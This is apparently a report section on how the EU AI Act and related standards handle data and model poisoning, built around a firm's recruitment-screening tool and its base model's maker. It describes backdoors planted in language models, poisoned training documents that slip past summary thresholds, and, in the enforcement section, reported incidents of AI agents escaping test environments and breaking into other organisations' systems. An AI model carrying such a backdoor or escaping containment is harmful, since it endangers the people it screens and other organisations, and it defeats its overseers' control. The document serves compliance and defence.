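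After an enquiry, the standards bodies must deal with the comments and approve a final text. The standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities would then start by assuming that a provider who followed the standard had met the requirements it covers. Until then, providers can use prEN 18282 to plan their work, but its clauses may change.

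A separate standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to support Article 10. It belongs to another working group of the same committee, and that group's convenor discussed the article's requirements in a June 2025 talk (Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The two standards cover different problems in the broker's data, which can represent applicants badly even without poisoning, or represent them well with few errors and still include 90 doctored applications.

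EN 304 223, a standard from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It comes closer than the AI Act to prescribing particular controls. For example, it calls on developers to record where and when they obtained public training data, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affects them. It also calls on them to publish hashes of the model components they release to others.

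The firm can use ETSI EN 304 223 as a checklist and as evidence that it followed recognised practice. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act, and following the ETSI standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, including software. A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus added it to the AI Act as Article 42(3).

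The rule applies only if the product's EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A manufacturer could not rely on encrypted connections and prompt software updates while ignoring poisoned training data. The rule also covers only cybersecurity, so the provider still has to meet Article 15(4) on errors and faults, Article 10 on data and the other requirements.

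The screening firm probably cannot use this route while the tool stays in-house, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies make available on the market. If it sold the tool to other employers as installable software, both laws would probably apply.

### The new dates

The requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in the categories of Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates:

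- 2 December 2027 for systems in the categories of Annex III, including the screening tool
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws in Annex I

The delay applies equally to all five articles discussed here, from Article 10 to Article 17. In the preamble, the European Union attributes it partly to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. The EU wants the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but the new dates do not depend on whether prEN 18282 is finished.

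Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the firm launches its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the high-risk requirements will not apply to it. Replacing the base model would probably count as a significant change, but retraining the same model on another year of applications might not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

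The exemption gives the firm a legal reason to launch early, but little practical reason to do so. An attacker can plant doctored applications before December 2027, and the firm can hash the broker's delivery on the day it arrives only if it has already set up the procedure.

### The screening tool's compliance file

The table matches the requirements to controls the firm could use. The Act leaves the choice of controls largely to the provider, so other combinations could also comply.

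| Requirement | Control | Evidence to keep | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4): errors and faults | An older version in reserve, and a plan for manual screening | Results of a practice switch to each | The older version may contain the same poison |
| Article 15(4): feedback loops | Recruiters check new labels before retraining | The labels they checked and changed | The tool's advice may have influenced the recruiters |
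| Article 15(5): preventing and detecting data poisoning | Manifests, questions to the broker, searches of the applications | Signed manifests, the broker's answers, flagged items and what the firm did about them | Poison that arrived before the first hash and looks normal |
| Article 15(5): preventing and detecting model poisoning | Signature check, registry approval, scans before and after fine-tuning | Signer's identity, model version, hashes and scan results | A backdoor planted by a skilled maker |
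| Article 15(5): responding, resolving and controlling | Withdrawal, retraining without the bad source, rereading a sample of rejections | Incident log, list of affected models, results of new tests | Harm done before anyone noticed |
| Article 10: data quality and origin | A source and batch number for every application | Employer, date and original purpose, or "unknown" | The broker may not know or may lie |
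| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | One file that links data, base model, training run and finished tool | Dated versions of the file, with signed test reports | The base model's training data |
| Article 12: logs | Tool version and model hash in every log entry | The logs, in storage that recruiters and engineers cannot edit | Logs show what the tool decided but not why |
| Article 17: quality management | Written procedures with a named person responsible for each | Approvals, refusals and reasons for any exceptions | Staff can follow every procedure and still miss the poison |

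## What the EU AI Act asks of model suppliers

The screening firm's compliance file still lacks an account of the base model's training data, which only the model's maker can supply. The AI Act treats such makers as providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, their duties took effect on 2 August 2025, more than two years before the firm's own duties begin. Makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

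### Documentation under Article 53

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the current text, gives the maker of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation and hand it to the authorities on request
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

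Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* does the same for the documentation for companies such as the screening firm. Both cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the maker curated it. Annex XI also covers how the maker obtained and selected the data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources, but the firm has no right to see this additional information. A search for poisoned data would fit under the detection of unsuitable sources, although the annex doesn't mention poisoning.

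Much of the information that a company receives about a model it builds on is practical. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it includes the tasks the model should perform and the types of system that can include it. Under Article 53, the documentation must be good enough for the company to meet its own obligations, which include describing where training data came from. But the same article protects trade secrets, so the model's maker could argue that "filtered text from the public web" is all it has to disclose about provenance.

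The exception for open models matters more to the screening firm. A maker doesn't have to produce either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. It must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

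Many open-weight models do not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. A firm should read the licence before assuming that the model's maker has no obligations to it.

### The public summary as a security record

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a template for the summary in July 2025. It has sections for general information, data sources and data processing. Makers give the amount of training data only in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

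The level of detail depends on the kind of source:

| Source | What the summary gives | What someone tracing poison would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Exact version, hashes and any items removed |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description | Their names, as a minimum |
| Web pages the maker collected | Names of the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and the address, date and hash of each page |
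| Private datasets from other companies | The kind of data, and the names of datasets that are already publicly known | Seller, batch and delivery date |
| Text from other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | The instructions given to those models and the filters applied |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for the same type of content. A maker that trains on 2 trillion tokens from public text datasets would therefore not have to name a dataset of 50 billion tokens. Such a dataset could contain the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, since it is more than 100,000 times their combined size.

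The list of domains has a similar weakness. If an attacker spread 250 pages over 25 small websites, those sites would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains that the summary must list. Smaller companies can list even fewer, the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. A site's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it. If a site is listed, the summary shows only that the maker collected something from it. Most makers use Wikipedia, for example, but listing it doesn't show whether their copy contained a vandal's edit.

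The summary contains no training examples, so nobody could find poisoned data with it alone. It is more useful once somebody else has found the poison. If researchers reported a backdoor in a large public dataset, the firm could check within minutes whether its base model's maker had named that dataset. The firm could also see whether the maker had trained on another model's output, which can pass on a hidden preference.

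These limits follow from the summary's purpose. The Act's preamble describes it as an aid for copyright holders and others with legitimate interests, and says it should be broad rather than technically detailed. The preamble also says the AI Office should check whether makers have met the duty without going through the training data work by work. Gaps in a summary could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

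### Theft and tampering in Article 55

Article 55 adds duties for makers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists these duties, which include testing the model with adversarial inputs, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and providing an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

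The Act does not define adequate protection. Article 15 specifically mentions data poisoning and model poisoning, but Article 55 mentions neither. The concerns listed in the preamble are mainly leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, theft and ways around safety measures. However, the preamble includes datasets among the things a maker could secure, and its term "cyberattacks" is broad enough to cover an intruder who alters them.

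The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A maker that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

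In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They have to state which attackers their security should withstand, including outside groups and insiders. An appendix divides the measures into five groups:

- general security, such as access control and software updates
- protection of unreleased weights, for example by encrypting them and keeping track of every copy
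- protection of the interfaces through which staff and software can reach those weights
- measures against insiders, including background checks
- outside reviews and tests of the security itself

The two groups on unreleased weights deal mainly with theft. Only one measure, in the group on insiders, explicitly addresses poisoned data. Under it, signatories check their training data for signs of tampering. The appendix does not specify how thorough the check should be or what share of the poisoned data it should find. Some of the other measures help against both theft and tampering, since an intruder who cannot reach the weights cannot copy or alter them.

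The limits on the commitment also make more sense for theft than for tampering. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But an attacker who plants a backdoor in the exempt model could still harm everyone who uses it. The commitment also ends when the maker publishes the weights. Downloaders then need a signature to tell the genuine files from altered ones, and the security commitment does not require one.

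Adversarial testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never submit it. If the screening firm's base model is too small to have systemic risk, the Act doesn't require its maker to do this testing or meet the other systemic-risk duties.

### Written agreements under Article 25

Article 25 requires a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act as Article 17, so for recruitment tools it also applies from 2 December 2027.

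This gives the firm a basis for requesting things that Article 53 does not mention. It could ask the maker of its base model to:

- sign every release and supply a manifest
- describe how it searched the training data for poison and what it found
- report any poisoned source within a few days of discovering it
- say which versions of the model were trained on that source
- answer questions from the authorities that the firm cannot answer itself

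Article 25 does not guarantee that the maker will agree to all of this. The maker's help has to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the maker can protect its trade secrets. A request for signed files would be easy to justify because the signing tools are free and widely available, but demanding a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would be unreasonable.

Under Article 25, suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This exception would cover the firm's training framework and data-cleaning libraries but not its base model. The maker of an open model may not have to write documentation for the firm under Article 53 but still need an agreement with it.

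It is unclear how this would work when thousands of users download the same model. The publisher may not know that a particular firm has downloaded it, and a standard licence usually disclaims responsibility instead of promising help. The publisher could offer one set of terms to all high-risk users, or forbid high-risk uses in its licence. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, which would help small companies with little bargaining power.

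It is also unclear whether Article 25 covers the broker, because it does not list datasets, though a dataset might count as a component. The firm doesn't need to settle this, because it is paying for the 60,000 applications and can put its conditions in the purchase contract.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. A rough formula for the computation is

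operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. If the firm's 200,000 applications average 1,000 tokens each and it trains on them three times, it processes 600 million tokens. This takes about 2.9 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/8,000 of the threshold.

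If the firm doesn't know how much computation the maker used, it can compare its own figure with a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. Its figure would still be less than a thousandth of the lower threshold, so the firm doesn't have to publish a training summary for its modified model, though it remains the provider of the high-risk screening tool. Even a company above the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

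The rule spares small companies paperwork, but it also means that alterations to models can go undocumented. Anyone who published a model with a backdoor that took little compute to add, like those Paxton-Fear and AISLE made, would be far below the threshold and would have no duty under Article 53 to describe the change. The original maker's summary would cover only the original training.

### Enforcement since August 2026

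For the first year, the Commission could not issue fines for breaches of these duties. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, whose company represents model makers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says that makers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of requests.

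One set of requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they included leading developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of their models may still be within the transition period, and a request does not establish that a company broke the law. But a year after the duty began, anyone tracing a poisoned dataset through these companies' models would have had no summary to consult.

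The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, says the Commission sent the questions the previous Friday. Bloomberg dates them to October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described an investigation on 14 October, so there may have been more than one round of questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

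In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information. The case may depend on whether the Act's research exemptions cover a model that escapes during internal testing. A similar question could arise if someone tampered with a model before its release.

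None of these accounts mentions poisoned data or altered weights. The requests are not public, though, so the AI Office may have asked about either as part of security. The first cases will probably clarify what makers must do to contain their own models sooner than what they must do to keep an attacker's documents out of the training data.

### The action plan on cybersecurity and AI

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026. It is sometimes dated to November because the plan's web page, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, shows an update on 24 November. The plan deals mainly with attackers who use AI and defenders who could use it to find software flaws.

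The plan's only sentence on poisoning says that organisations must carefully assess and mitigate risks including data and model poisoning, in line with the AI Act. It does not suggest a method or a level of protection. The plan also encourages organisations to use open-source models to look for flaws in their systems, and leaves advice on using AI models securely to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

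The Commission also plans to set criteria for outside evaluators and to support an EU centre for testing models, due in 2027. The evaluators would examine dangerous capabilities and makers' safeguards against them. They could also look for backdoors, but the plan does not mention this, and they may never evaluate smaller models.

### What the firm can ask its base model's maker

The firm's position depends largely on the licence. The table covers cases where the base model doesn't have systemic risk and Article 25 already applies.

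| What the firm wants | Model under a restrictive licence | Model under a free and open-source licence |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and curation of the training data | The maker must provide it, perhaps only in general terms | The maker has no duty under Article 53 |
| Public summary of training content | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Written agreement on information and help | Compulsory, but the details are negotiable | Apparently compulsory, but hard to obtain from a publisher who doesn't know the firm |
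| Signed files | If the agreement includes them | If the agreement includes them or the publisher signs voluntarily |
| Results of searches for poison | If the agreement includes them | If the agreement includes them or the publisher shares them voluntarily |
| Warning about a poisoned source | If the agreement includes it | The firm may have to follow public announcements |

The firm should write to the maker while it can still choose another model. It can attach the five requests and ask for a reply by a fixed date. Makers that have signed the transparency chapter of the Code promise to answer justified requests for further information from downstream companies within 14 days in normal circumstances. This promise may not help with an open model, because the chapter exempts models that qualify for the open-source exception.

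If a maker withholds documentation that the Act requires, the firm can complain to the AI Office. Mondaq points out that Article 89 gives this right to companies that build general-purpose models into their own systems, and that a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. This is a slow way to get a document, though, and the firm can use it only for information the Act requires makers to provide.

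If the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't answer the firm's letter, the firm has to do most of the checking itself. It can verify any signature, read the chat template, compare the weights with those of related models, and scan the model before and after fine-tuning, but it cannot reconstruct the list of training documents. In its technical documentation, it should put the public summary next to its own test results, mark missing details as "unknown", and keep the letter as evidence that it asked.
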